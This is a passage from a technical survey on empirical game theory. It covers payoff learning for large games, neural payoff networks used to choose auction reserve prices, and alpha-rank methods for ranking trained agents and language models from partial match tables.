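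Their other algorithm, G3L, assumes instead that each player's payoff depends on only a few others, as in the graphical games of Fearnley and colleagues. For each player, it starts with an empty list of neighbours and adds or removes one at a time, choosing the change that most improves the payoff predictions. It predicts the payoff for a combination of neighbours' strategies by averaging the payoffs observed with that combination. It then uses a solver designed for such games to find an equilibrium, and chooses its next queries near that equilibrium.

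The test was a voting game in which players want to vote for their favourite party but also to agree with their neighbours. Li and Wellman gave G3L 1,000 queries and compared it with a method in which one player at a time switches to a best response:

| Players | Parties | Regret, G3L | Regret, best-response method | Share of true neighbours found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.165 | 0.315 | 91% |
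| 100 | 3 | 0.298 | 0.513 | 70% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.075 | 0.661 | 92% |

G3L found fewer of the neighbours with three parties than with two because Li and Wellman had to limit neighbourhood size more strictly. With two parties they allowed six players per neighbourhood, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations to estimate. The same limit with three parties would give 729, so they lowered it to four players and 81 combinations, although players in these games have about five neighbours on average. They say they did this because larger tables slow down the equilibrium solver, but with 729 combinations, 1,000 queries would also have left little more than one observation for each.

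Few real situations fit either assumption exactly, so Li and Wellman also used a game in which 100 people each choose one of three levels of crime. Payoffs depend on both competition among all players and the influence of friends, and one parameter sets the balance. K-Roles did best when competition dominated, and G3L did best when friends' influence dominated. But even when friends' influence was strongest, K-Roles with two roles was nearly as good as G3L. Apparently, players with different friends can have incentives similar enough that a model with the wrong structure still gives a usable equilibrium. K-Roles requires a strategy to mean the same thing for every player, because it compares payoffs strategy by strategy. Matching up the strategies of players with different options remains an open problem.

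## One model for many auction designs: choosing a reserve price

An auction designer has to compare many games, because each change to the rules changes how people bid. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules by the outcomes they produce in equilibrium. Empirical mechanism design uses equilibria computed from simulation data.

Sellers often adjust an auction's reserve price, the lowest bid that can win. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) notes that a reserve price raises revenue in many auction formats. The effect depends on how bidders respond, as the two-bidder auction from the section on continuous strategies shows. In that auction, values lie between 0 and 1. Without a reserve, both bidders bid half their value, and the seller earns 0.333 on average.

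Suppose the seller now sets a reserve of 0.25. If the bidders still bid half their value, nobody with a value below 0.5 could win, and revenue would fall to 0.292. But half the value is no longer the best bid. In the new equilibrium, a bidder whose value $v$ is at least the reserve $r$ bids $v/2 + r^2/(2v)$, and the seller earns

$$\frac13 + r^2 - \frac{4r^3}{3},$$

which is 0.375 for a reserve of 0.25. A seller who judged the reserve by the old bids would have rejected a change that raises revenue by an eighth. The best reserve is 0.5, with revenue of 0.417.

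*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that formulas like this exist only for a few auction formats and distributions of values. An analyst can simulate other auctions, but each reserve price creates a separate game with its own payoff table. Past studies have therefore compared only a few settings. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (Gatchel and Wellman, 2026) cites one study of five storage costs in a supply chain and another of 14 reserve settings in online advertising.

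### Adding the setting to the network's input

In *Learning Parameterized Families of Games*, Gatchel and Wiedenbeck (2023) added the setting that the analyst wants to vary as an input to the deviation-payoff network of Sokota and colleagues. They generate training data in much the same way, but simulate each example under a randomly drawn setting. The resulting network covers what they call a game family, a set of games that differ only in that setting.

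The extra input lets the network use data from one setting to improve its predictions for others. If the setting is the number of players, a run with 95 players can help the network predict payoffs in games with 94 or 96. A payoff table can't share data this way because a 95-player profile doesn't exist in a game with 94 or 96 players.

Gatchel and Wiedenbeck tested this on the generated sine games that Sokota and colleagues had used, with five strategies and between 90 and 100 players. They compared one network trained on all the data with 11 separate networks, one for each number of players. For example, with 55,000 training examples, the single network trained on all of them and each separate network trained on 5,000. The single network predicted deviation payoffs more accurately at every data size they tried. The separate networks came close only when each had nearly as much data as the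 single network, so matching its accuracy with separate networks would take about 11 times as many queries overall.

The result was the same for a continuous setting that controls how many strategies influence each part of the payoff. The largest test split 100,000 examples among 100 separate networks, and the single network still did better. Widening the range from 10 player counts to 50, with the same total data, did not notably change the error.

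They also extended the practice of sampling near candidate equilibria. An equilibrium for 60 players may not be one for 80, so the new queries have to be close to both the candidate mixture and the setting where it was a candidate. Training on 44,000 examples and then adding about 11,000 chosen this way gave more accurate regret estimates than training on 55,000 at once.

An analyst can also use a single network to follow an equilibrium as the setting changes. In one game, the equilibrium probabilities changed between 50 and 75 players in ways that an analyst who modelled only 50, 75 and 100 players would have missed.

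All of these tests used settings within the range of the training data. None involved private information, whereas bidders in an auction know things about themselves that others don't.

### A search auction with a second chance to bid

Gatchel and Wellman studied an auction in which five advertisers compete for four advertising slots on a search page. Each advertiser has a private type, which is information about itself that its rivals don't have. The type consists of the value of a click to the advertiser, drawn uniformly between 0 and 25, and a quality score, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that affects how often people click on the ad.

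The auction ranks advertisers by effective bid, which is the bid multiplied by the quality score. An advertiser needs an effective bid of at least the reserve to win a slot. With a reserve of 8, an advertiser with a quality score of 0.5 has to bid at least 16 per click. One with a score of 0.3 would have to bid more than 25, so it can't take part. About 30% of advertisers can meet a reserve of 8, and about 9% can meet a reserve of 15. Winners pay by a second-price rule, so the price of a slot depends on the next bid down.

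Bidding has two stages. After the first bids, each advertiser learns its provisional slot and price, and what the other slots would cost if nobody else changed their bid. It can then submit a new bid, but this reaches the auction in time only with some probability, so advertisers have a reason to choose their first bid carefully. Revising can also leave an advertiser worse off, because the others may revise at the same time.

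The ten strategies combine five first bids with two ways of using the second stage. The first bid is the advertiser's value, rounded down, minus 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. In the second stage, the advertiser either keeps this bid or switches to the best reply to the provisional result.

This game has 2,002 profiles at each reserve price. Building a separate table for each of 300 reserves would require simulating 600,600 profiles, each many times. Gatchel and Wellman trained their networks on a million observations. Each observation includes a deviating advertiser's payoff from each of the ten strategies when the other four advertisers draw theirs from a mixture.

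### Payoffs before and after learning one's type

In the two-bidder auction without a reserve, a bidder with value $x$ who bids half of it wins with probability $x$ and then earns $x/2$. The expected payoff is therefore $x^2/2$, which is 0.405 for a value of 0.9 and 0.02 for a value of 0.2. This is an interim payoff, the expected payoff of a player who knows their own type but not the others'. Averaging over the player's own type as well gives the ex ante payoff, which is 1/6 here.

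In symbols, if $u_j(\sigma, r \mid t)$ is the interim deviation payoff of strategy $j$ for a player of type $t$, when the others play the mixture $\sigma$ and the reserve is $r$, then the ex ante deviation payoff is

$$u_j(\sigma, r) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[u_j(\sigma, r \mid t)\right].$$

A strategy in this game assigns a bid to each type. Players choose it before they know their type, so the solver needs ex ante payoffs. Gatchel and Wellman compared two ways of estimating them. The ex ante network predicts them directly from the mixture and the reserve. The interim network also takes the deviator's type as input, and the analyst then averages its predictions over types.

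Both learn from the same simulated data. Suppose there are $m$ pairs of a mixture and a reserve, with $o$ observations of each, and let $y_{kij}$ be what strategy $j$ earned in observation $i$ of pair $k$, when the deviator's type was $t_{ki}$. With $|S|$ strategies, the ex ante network minimises

$$\frac{1}{m|S|}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{1}{o}\sum_{i=1}^{o} y_{kij} - \hat u_j(\sigma_k, r_k)\right)^2,$$

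and the interim network minimises

$$\frac{1}{mo|S|}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{o}\sum_{j}\left(y_{kij} - \hat u_j(\sigma_k, r_k \mid t_{ki})\right)^2.$$

The ex ante network learns from averages, so it gets $m$ examples and no record of which types earned which payoffs. The interim network gets all $m \times o$ observations with their types. Gatchel and Wellman divided the million observations in six ways, from 10,000 pairs with 100 observations each to 200,000 pairs with five each, and trained one network of each kind on every dataset. They tuned the two kinds separately, trying 700 configurations for each network.

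To get an ex ante payoff from the interim network, the analyst draws $n$ random types and averages the predictions:

$$\hat u_j(\sigma, r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat u_j(\sigma, r \mid t_i).$$

This takes computing time but no simulation. With 5,000 or 10,000 types, the interim network's payoff predictions were as accurate as the ex ante network's on reserves within the training range. With 1,000 types, they were slightly less accurate.

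The data are very noisy. The variance of the training payoffs falls from 1.60 when each is an average of five observations to 0.21 when each is an average of 100. This implies that a single observation has a standard deviation of about 2.7, although the true deviation payoffs at these reserves lie between about 0.6 and 2.9. Part of the noise comes from the deviator's own type, which the interim network can account for.

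### How much theory favours interim payoffs

Gatchel and Wellman also cite a theoretical reason to learn interim payoffs. In *Learning Utilities and Equilibria in Non-Truthful Auctions*, Fu and Lin (2020) studied how to estimate the payoffs of all possible bidding strategies from a sample of the bidders' values, in auctions for one item where the winner pays their own bid.

If strategies are unrestricted, no finite sample of values is enough to estimate all their payoffs. When a rival's value can be anywhere between 0 and 1, two strategies can make the same bids at every sampled value and very different bids everywhere else. Fu and Lin therefore consider only monotone strategies, which never bid less when the value is higher. Bidders lose nothing by this, because for any other strategy there is a monotone one that does at least as well. Fu and Lin proved that a sample of order $n/\epsilon^2$,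 up to logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate the interim payoffs of all monotone strategies to within $\epsilon$, where $n$ is the number of bidders. An exact equilibrium computed from the sampled values has regret of at most $2\epsilon$ in the true auction, just as with an estimated payoff table.

According to Gatchel and Wellman, ex ante payoffs have no such guarantee. The evidence for this is weak. Fu and Lin's 2020 paper makes the point in a remark, without a theorem. *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions* (Fu and Lin, 2025) gives an example with a single bidder, who always wins and earns their value minus their bid. No finite sample can determine this bidder's average payoff for all strategies and all value distributions.

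But that example again allows any strategy. If the strategy is monotone, the bid rises with the value, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the sampling error in the averages of all functions that rise with the value at once. For functions between 0 and 1, 738 samples are enough to estimate all these averages to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The same argument works with several bidders, because the value a bidder can expect to win and the amount they can expect to pay both rise with their value. So for monotone strategies, a finite sample is enough for ex ante payoffs too, contrary to the 2020 remark.

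Neither result applies directly to the search auction, which has four slots, two-part types and only ten strategies. The experiments are better evidence for interim learning in that auction.

### Beyond the training range

An analyst has to choose the range of reserves to simulate before knowing where the best one is. If the range is too narrow, the network has to extrapolate. Gatchel and Wellman trained on reserves up to 8 and tested on reserves from 0.05 to 15, in steps of 0.05.

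To measure the errors, they needed nearly exact payoffs. For each reserve, they simulated 10,000 auctions for every combination of opponents' strategies that could arise from a mixture of up to three strategies. There are 505 such combinations, so the test data took about 1.5 billion simulated auctions across all the reserves, which was possible only because the simulator is fast.

At each reserve price, they ran replicator dynamics from 11 starting mixtures, using each network's predictions. They treated a result as a candidate equilibrium if its predicted regret was at most 0.01. They then estimated its true regret with 10,000 simulated auctions for each combination of opponents' strategies, and confirmed the candidate if that estimate was also at most 0.01. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of all solver runs, averaged over the six networks of each kind. The interim predictions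 are averages over 1,000 types.

| Outcome | Ex ante, reserves up to 8 | Interim, reserves up to 8 | Ex ante, reserves above 8 | Interim, reserves above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 98.4% | 98.1% | 47.6% | 98.1% |
| Rejected | 1.6% | 1.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% |
| Solver failed | 0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0% |

Within the training range, no network had more than 3% of its results rejected. Above that range, every ex ante network had at least 39% rejected, while the worst interim network had 4.3%. Most of the ex ante solver failures happened because the network predicted a payoff of zero for every strategy. The paper's version of replicator dynamics can't continue from there because it multiplies each strategy's probability by its payoff.

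Of the 140 reserve prices above 8, the ex ante networks left an average of 69 without a confirmed equilibrium, and the interim networks left an average of two. At 51 reserve prices, none of the six ex ante networks produced a confirmed equilibrium.

The rejected candidates all had a predicted regret of at most 0.01 under the ex ante network, so only the confirmation runs revealed the problem. The ex ante networks failed the test even though it was somewhat easier at high reserves, where true deviation payoffs range from about 0.01 to 1.2 and a regret of 0.01 can be a large share of the payoff.

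A simpler case shows why knowing the type helps. Suppose one buyer can buy an item at a fixed price $r$, and the buyer's type is a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 25. A buyer with value $v$ earns $v-r$ if this is positive and nothing otherwise. The average payoff over all values is $(25-r)^2/50$, which is 8.82 at a price of 4 and 5.78 at a price of 8. Extending a straight line through these two points to a price of 15 gives 0.46, but the true average is 2.00. A model that takes the value as input only has to learn that the payoff is the value minus the price, or zero if that is negative. The data for prices up to 8 include many buyers with values above the price and many with values below it, and the same rule holds at a price of 15.

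In the search auction, the corresponding boundary is where the value times the quality score equals the reserve. Gatchel and Wellman suggest that the interim network learns this relationship between type, reserve and payoff. At high reserves few advertisers can take part, but those who can may earn a lot by bidding below their value. The ex ante network has only the average payoff across advertisers who can take part and those who can't.

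The interim networks extrapolated better only when the training data covered a wide enough range of reserves. Gatchel and Wellman retrained both kinds of network using only data with reserves up to a limit, which they set to each whole number from 1 to 7. With a limit of 6 or 7, the interim networks still extrapolated well and the ex ante networks did not. With a limit of 4 or 5, the two kinds did about equally well. With a limit of 3 or less, both became inaccurate soon after leaving the training range.

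Oddly, the ex ante networks extrapolated best when trained only on reserves up to 4, and got worse as the training range widened. Gatchel and Wellman attribute this to the networks overfitting to payoffs that change more abruptly at high reserves. The interim networks improved steadily with a wider range.

However, each step down in the limit also removed about an eighth of the data, and the network designs were still the ones tuned on the full dataset. So the experiment can't show whether the interim networks need a wide range of reserves, a lot of data, or both. The evidence so far also comes from only one auction. An analyst with a new simulator would have to find out by simulating some reserves outside the training range.

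### The revenue curve

For each of the 300 reserves, Gatchel and Wellman averaged the seller's expected revenue over the confirmed equilibria. A game can have several equilibria with different revenues, so when they used only the first one the solver returned, neighbouring reserves sometimes gave different equilibria and the revenue curve jumped.

The curves from the different networks have similar shapes, with a plateau at reserves from about 6 to 8 and no clear best value. The ex ante curves have long gaps above 8, so a seller who relied on one of them couldn't rule out a second peak near 11. The interim curves fill these gaps and show that the best reserve is below 9. Extrapolation didn't find a better reserve here, but it showed that the seller didn't need to simulate higher ones.

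They also tried to find the best reserve without solving all 300 games, using hill climbing (which moves to neighbouring reserves that earn more) and simulated annealing (which sometimes accepts a worse one). With five random starts, these searches solved between a third and a half of the games and found revenue that was on average within 2.25% of the best on the full grid. They confirmed equilibria only at the reserve that looked best at the end of each search.

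The networks predict bidders' payoffs but not the seller's revenue. To estimate the revenue of one candidate equilibrium during the search, Gatchel and Wellman sampled 100 profiles from it and simulated 10,000 auctions for each. The total was a million auctions, as many as there were training observations. Confirming an equilibrium also takes many auctions. Four opponents who mix over three strategies can play 15 different combinations, which requires 150,000 auctions at 10,000 each. With a slow simulator, an analyst would have to use much smaller samples for both steps, and the shared network would reduce only part of the total simulation time.

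### Strategies that beat the confirmed equilibria

An equilibrium over the ten strategies guarantees only that an advertiser cannot do better, on average over types, by switching to another of the ten. Each strategy subtracts the same amount from the value regardless of the advertiser's type, so an advertiser who knows its type may prefer to subtract a different amount.

Suppose two types are equally likely. Against the equilibrium, strategy A earns 1.0 for the low type and 5.0 for the high type, and strategy B earns 1.4 and 4.5. A earns more on average (3.0 versus 2.95), so nobody gains by switching to B for both types. But an advertiser who plays B when its type is low and A when it is high earns 3.2 on average. An analyst can see this from the interim payoffs but not from the ex ante payoffs, which are only the two averages.

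Gatchel and Wellman used their interim networks in this way:

1. Multiply each advertiser's value by its quality score, which gives its highest possible effective bid, and divide the range of results into five intervals that are about equally likely.
2. Draw 100,000 random types and predict the payoff of each of the ten strategies for each type, against the confirmed equilibrium.
3. In each interval, choose the strategy with the highest average prediction.
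4. Combine the five choices into one new strategy, and predict its gain over the equilibrium.

This took no new simulation or training. They then simulated the new strategies at the reserves with the highest revenue to measure the true gain. On average, the new strategy earned at least about 3% more than the equilibrium, a gain of more than 0.01. So the candidates that had passed the confirmation runs as 0.01-equilibria no longer qualified once the new strategy was allowed.

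With a reserve of 8, advertisers in the lowest three intervals can't reach the reserve, so their choice of strategy doesn't matter. The whole gain came from the choices in the top two intervals, and dividing those intervals more finely might lead to an even better strategy.

The confirmation runs only compared the equilibrium with the ten original strategies, so they weren't wrong. Fu and Lin's stricter definition of equilibrium requires that no type of bidder can gain from any other bid. The two definitions agree if the strategy set contains every possible rule for turning types into bids, but an empirical game's strategy set never does.

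The finding also affects the choice of reserve, because the revenue plateau from 6 to 8 assumes that advertisers are limited to the ten strategies. If they also used the new ones, the equilibria would change, and the revenue curve might too. To find out, an analyst would have to add the new strategies to the game, simulate them, retrain the network and solve again at each reserve, as PSRO does for a single game. Gatchel and Wellman didn't do this, so it's unknown whether the best reserve would stay between 6 and 8.

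## Ranking trained agents from part of their match table

An analyst with many trained agents may want to know which are strongest, either to release one or to choose opponents for further training. A 2020 version of PSRO by Muller and colleagues uses a ranking of the pool in place of an equilibrium. The data for ranking come from a match table, a two-player payoff table in which the strategies are agents and the payoffs are win rates.

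One match table for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, has 888 agents and so 393,828 pairings. At 100 matches per pairing, filling it takes about 39 million matches. A single game of chess at a minute per move takes about 40 minutes, and a game of Dota 2 can take two hours.

### Cycles, and the time a population spends on each agent

Suppose there are three agents with these win rates:

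| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| B | 30% | – | 60% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 50% |

A has the best average, but C usually beats it, B usually beats C, and A usually beats B. The averages also depend on which other agents are in the pool. Adding two copies of C, as might happen when a lab saves several versions of one agent, reverses the order to B 52.5%, C 50% and A 47.5%, although no agent has changed. The Elo system used in chess can't represent the cycle either, because it gives each agent a single rating.

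In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) proposed a ranking that allows for cycles. The method models a population in which everyone plays the same agent. Occasionally, one member tries a different agent, chosen at random. Members tend to copy whoever is doing better, so the new agent either spreads to the whole population or dies out. An agent's score is the long-run share of time that the population spends playing it.

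If $M_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s win rate against agent $j$, the chance that newcomer $j$ takes over from $i$ in a population of $m$ members is

$$\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-\alpha m\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=M_{ji}-M_{ij},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly members favour the better agent. With 50 members and $\alpha=10$, C takes over from A with probability 0.86, and A takes over from C with a probability of practically zero. As $\alpha$ grows, the two chances approach 1 and 0, so only the direction of each comparison matters. Most work on alpha-rank uses this limit, with a tiny chance of the weaker agent taking over so that the process can't get stuck.

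We can then draw the game as a response graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that beats it. Here the arrows run from A to C, from C to B and from B to A. When the population is on A, each step introduces B or C with equal probability. B dies out if introduced, while C takes over, so the population stays on A for two steps on average. The same holds for B and C, so the population spends equal time on each agent and each scores 1/3.

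If A beat C in 51% of matches instead of 40%, A would beat both rivals and score 1. Raising A's win rate against B from 70% to 99% would not change the scores. So the matches worth playing are those that determine which way an arrow points, and near-even pairings need the most matches. By the Hoeffding calculation used earlier, distinguishing a win rate from 50% with 95% confidence takes 47 matches if the rate is 70%, 185 if it is 60%, and 18,445 if it is 51%.

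Copies of an agent still change alpha-rank's scores. With three copies of C in the pool, B's score rises to 3/7, while A and each copy of C get 1/7. Nash averaging rates agents by how they do against an equilibrium of the match table. Copies don't affect its ratings, but it applies only to two-player zero-sum games.

### Stopping when the direction is clear

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, treat each arrow as a small bandit problem. Their algorithm is called ResponseGraphUCB:

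1. List every comparison that the response graph needs.
2. Pick a pairing that appears in an unsettled comparison and play one match.
3. Update the average result and its confidence interval, and cross off any comparison whose two intervals no longer overlap.
4. When the list is empty, compute alpha-rank from the averages.

The analyst sets the confidence level in advance, and every arrow in the final graph is correct with at least that probability. The algorithm assumes no pattern across the table, but it requires that no two compared payoffs are equal, because their confidence intervals would keep overlapping however many matches were run.

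The method also covers games with several players in different roles. Each player has a separate population, and the graph compares any two profiles that differ in one player's choice. Ten agents that play simulated soccer give 100 profiles and 900 comparisons. Rowland and colleagues tested the algorithm on that game, on a three-player version of Kuhn poker (a tiny card game) with three agents per player, and on small random games. They drew match results from known tables, with a limit of 100,000 matches for soccer and poker.

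On soccer, the versions with proper confidence intervals used up the whole budget before settling every comparison. Requiring more confidence increased the total number of wrong arrows in the graph. One sampling rule plays the same two profiles until it has settled their comparison, so at strict settings it spent most of the budget on very few profiles and left many other arrows wrong. On the random games, a variant that accepts slightly overlapping intervals needed roughly a tenth of the matches, but it loses the guarantee.

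Using the game's symmetry helped more. In an example with two agents, the algorithm played 244 matches when it treated all four profiles as unrelated, but only 20 matches of a single pairing once Rowland and colleagues built in the fact that one agent's win is the other's loss.

When the budget runs out early, their method can also compute the range of scores that the unsettled arrows allow. In the three-agent example, if the direction between A and C were still unsettled, A's score could be anything from 1/3 to 1, and the analyst would know to run the next matches between A and C.

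### Playing the match that says most about the ranking

ResponseGraphUCB tries to settle the direction of every arrow, including those that can't affect the ranking. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) shows this with a game of two good agents and two bad ones. The good agents always beat the bad ones, and the second good agent beats the first in 55% of matches, so the second good agent scores 1 and the others 0. The bad agents are exactly even with each other, so ResponseGraphUCB can never settle which is better and keeps running matches between them, even though the answer doesn't matter for the ranking.

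Rashid and colleagues' method keeps a Gaussian-process belief over the whole match table. Drawing many tables from this belief and computing alpha-rank for each gives a belief about the ranking. The next match is the one expected to reduce the uncertainty in that belief most:

1. For each pairing, draw an imaginary result from the current belief and update the belief as if the result were real.
2. Draw several hundred tables from the updated belief, compute their alpha-ranks, and measure the entropy of the results.
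3. Repeat for 10 or 20 imaginary results and average the entropies.
4. Play the pairing with the lowest average, update the belief with the real results, and start again.

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. If two rankings are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. A result that makes one of them 90% likely reduces it to 0.47 bits, while a match between the two bad agents leaves it at 1 bit. Jordan and colleagues' information-gain search uses a similar idea to find equilibria.

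Choosing which match to play takes a lot of computing. With four agents, choosing one pairing takes 16 × 10 × 500 = 80,000 alpha-rank computations. For AlphaStar's 888 agents, it would take about two billion, even counting each pairing only once. Rashid and colleagues therefore play the chosen pairing many times before choosing again. They also propose a rule that takes less computing. It picks the match expected to change the belief most, as measured by the Wasserstein distance between the old and new beliefs.

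In the game with four agents, both rules concentrated on the two good agents but beat ResponseGraphUCB only slightly. They beat it clearly in the game with three good agents in a cycle and five bad ones, where 10 of the 28 pairings are even matches between bad agents, which favors a method that can ignore them. The entropy rule also did better on random games with four strategies, but one of the two ways of estimating entropy performed poorly in the larger game.

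The Gaussian process can also include assumptions about the table. Both of Rashid and colleagues' rules needed far fewer matches when it included the assumptions that win rates in a pairing add up to 100% and that all matches between a good and a bad agent have the same win rate. Their rules still beat ResponseGraphUCB by a wide margin when it was given the same information. But the test is generous, because an analyst who already knew which agents were good would have much less ranking left to do.

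They proved that the error goes to zero for a version that plans all its matches together, but the version they ran chooses one pairing at a time. They also had to update the belief 100 times on each imaginary result, because a single update left hardly any difference between pairings.

### Filling in the table from a few entries

Playing even one match per pairing in AlphaStar's pool takes 393,828 matches. Low-rank matrix completion plays only a minority of the pairings and predicts the results of the rest from them. A table has low rank if a few numbers per agent are enough to reproduce all its entries.

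Elo is the simplest example. If A beats B at odds of 4 to 1 (80%) and B beats C at 2 to 1 (67%), then Elo predicts that A beats C at 8 to 1 (89%). Odds multiply, so log-odds add, and the log-odds of $i$ beating $j$ is the difference between their ratings. A table of such differences has rank 2, and one result per agent against a common opponent is enough to fill it. A rank-2 table can also describe a cycle, since the log-odds table of any three agents has rank at most 2. Each further pair of dimensions allows another way for agents' styles to interact.

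In a preliminary test on the soccer game, Rowland and colleagues hid part of the table and completed the win rates, the odds or the log-odds. They repeated this 20 times for each combination of assumed rank and share of entries seen, and computed alpha-rank from the results. Completing the log-odds generally gave the most accurate rankings. If Elo were exactly right, the odds would have an even lower rank of 1. *Ranking Recovery from Limited Comparisons using Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Levy, Vahid and Giryes, 2018) had already ranked items by completing a transformed table of rank 1. The log-odds probably worked better than the odds because winning 99% of matches gives odds of 99 while losing 99% gives 0.01, so a few one-sided pairings dominate the fit to the odds.

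Rowland and colleagues suggest bandit sampling when the analyst can afford to play every pairing at least once, and completion when that isn't feasible.

*Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2021) develops a full method based on matrix completion. The analyst picks a rank $r$ and plays a random selection of pairings, several times each if results are noisy. A standard completion algorithm fills in the rest of the table, and the analyst computes alpha-rank from the result. The paper proves that for $n$ agents, on the order of $nr\log n$ entries are enough if the table really has rank $r$ and its structure is spread evenly over the agents. For 888 agents and a rank of 32, that is about 193,000 of 788,544 entries, ignoring an unspecified constant factor.

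In tests on twelve games, Du and colleagues used 60% to 80% fewer entries. Those entries were exact win rates, so the method reduced the number of pairings, and each pairing still needs enough matches to estimate its win rate. Their theorem also gives a sufficient number of matches per pairing when results are noisy, but with ten agents the formula contains a factor of about 10²². Rowland and colleagues' theorem for finite $\alpha$ has the same kind of factor, yet in their experiments roughly 1,000 matches per profile gave reasonably accurate rankings.

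Seven of the twelve tables, including AlphaStar's, have full or almost full rank, so the low-rank assumption is strictly false for them. Du and colleagues still approximated the AlphaStar table with a rank-32 matrix. Such an approximation works when its errors are small and don't reverse any arrow that affects the ranking.

### A specialist that the sample misses

Suppose 20 agents form a ladder in which each beats the one below it at odds of 5 to 4. Elo ratings describe this ladder exactly and predict that the top agent will beat the bottom agent in 98.6% of matches. Now suppose the bottom agent has learned a strategy that works only against the top agent, and beats it in 70% of matches.

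If an analyst plays a random 30% of the 190 pairings, there is a 70% chance that the champion never meets the specialist. In that case, the ladder's rank-2 log-odds table fits every sampled result perfectly and gives the champion a 98.6% chance of beating the specialist. Alpha-rank on the completed table then gives the champion a score of 100%. In the true response graph, the specialist displaces the champion, any of the other 18 agents displaces the specialist, and the population climbs back up the ladder. The champion's true score is 18/37, or 49%, while the second-best agent gets 26% and the specialist gets 3%.

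Testing the completed table on held-out results would reveal the mistake only if they included that one pairing. Choosing the pairings adaptively wouldn't help either, since the other 189 results are exactly what the ladder predicts. An information-gain rule whose prior assumed a ladder would treat the missing result as almost certain, so it would give that pairing almost no priority.

The table with the specialist has rank 4, which is still low for 20 agents. The theorem does not help because the table has high coherence, meaning that much of its structure is concentrated in a few rows or columns. *Active Algorithms For Preference Learning Problems with Multiple Populations* (2016) gives the standard result that the number of random entries needed rises in proportion to coherence. When the structure is concentrated in a single pairing, the bound exceeds the number of entries in the table.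 Even an ordinary table can have several completions of the same low rank. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) includes a four-by-four example in which a completion of the correct rank matches every known entry but is wrong elsewhere.

An analyst can easily find the specialist by playing every pairing a few times. In three matches against the champion, the specialist has a 97% chance of winning at least once, compared with about 4% for an ordinary bottom agent. Playing all pairings three times takes 570 matches. Playing only the apparent champion against every other agent three times takes 57, and also serves as a confirmation run for the top place.

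Match data left over from training cause a further problem. Training often pairs agents of similar strength, so the sample isn't random. According to *Partial Matrix Completion* (Kanade, Hazan and Kalai, 2022), completing a whole table from unevenly sampled entries can be highly inaccurate. The paper's algorithm also returns a large subset of entries for which the completion is accurate, so an analyst would know which entries to rely on.

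### Choosing evaluations for today's AI agents

Similar questions now arise for general AI agents, which developers evaluate on many separate tasks. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as a sequence of rounds. In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent, and updates its ranking. The paper compares more than a dozen methods on generated data with eight agents and 50 tasks, and on published scores of eight agents on 57 Atari video games.

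The table shows each method's average ranking error over 10,000 rounds, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. "Top three" measures only whether the best three agents are at the top of the ranking in the right order. Soft Condorcet optimisation fits ratings that disagree as little as possible with the observed orderings.

| Method | Generated data, top three | Atari, top three | Atari, all eight |
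|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.242 | 0.260 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Soft Condorcet optimisation | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Proportional task selection | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

Averaging was the best method on these generated data and the worst on Atari, even though Lanctot and colleagues had rescaled every game's scores to the same range. Nash averaging did badly on both. It treats the choice of tasks as an opponent's move, so it puts more weight on tasks where agents score poorly, and those tasks may give little information about the overall ranking.

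The Atari result needs some caution because nobody knows the true ranking of those agents. Lanctot and colleagues instead used the ranking that differs least from the orderings in the 57 games, which favours methods that count orderings over methods that average scores. Most of the methods also picked tasks and agents at random, so the experiment mainly compares ways of combining results. The main exception is proportional task selection, which concentrates on a small set of tasks that represents the others. It was the best method on generated data in which the agents' rankings varied more between tasks. Lanctot and colleagues also describe a 2025 method by Angelopoulos and colleagues for dividing an evaluation budget between reliable, expensive raters and cheaper, weaker ones.

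In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) choose which models to compare and which prompts to use, and people judge which answer is better. A standard sorting algorithm picks each pair of models. For 46 models, merge sort needs at most 213 of the 1,035 possible pairings.

Within a pairing, a sequential test collects judgements until one model is clearly ahead. The test keeps an evidence score for each model, starting at 1. In a typical setting, a judgement for a model multiplies its score by 1.5 and a judgement against it multiplies it by 0.5, apart from a correction for how the prompt was chosen. The test stops when either score reaches 20, which limits the chance of naming the wrong winner to 5%. Eight judgements in a row for the same model are enough. The method accepts a higher chance of error in pairings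 that take many judgements to settle, especially when the two models are nearly tied. That makes sense for a ranking meant to agree with most preferences, but reversing one near-tie can change every model's alpha-rank score.

On three datasets of recorded preferences, the quicksort version used 9.7%, 21.8% and 6.8% of the available judgements. Its rankings agreed with the recorded preferences 61.0%, 59.3% and 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.6%, 59.8% and 75.0% for a standard model fitted to all the data. Choosing prompts with the help of a language model took fewer judgements than choosing them at random in only 57% to 59% of trials, so most of the saving seems to come from the sorting and the early stopping.

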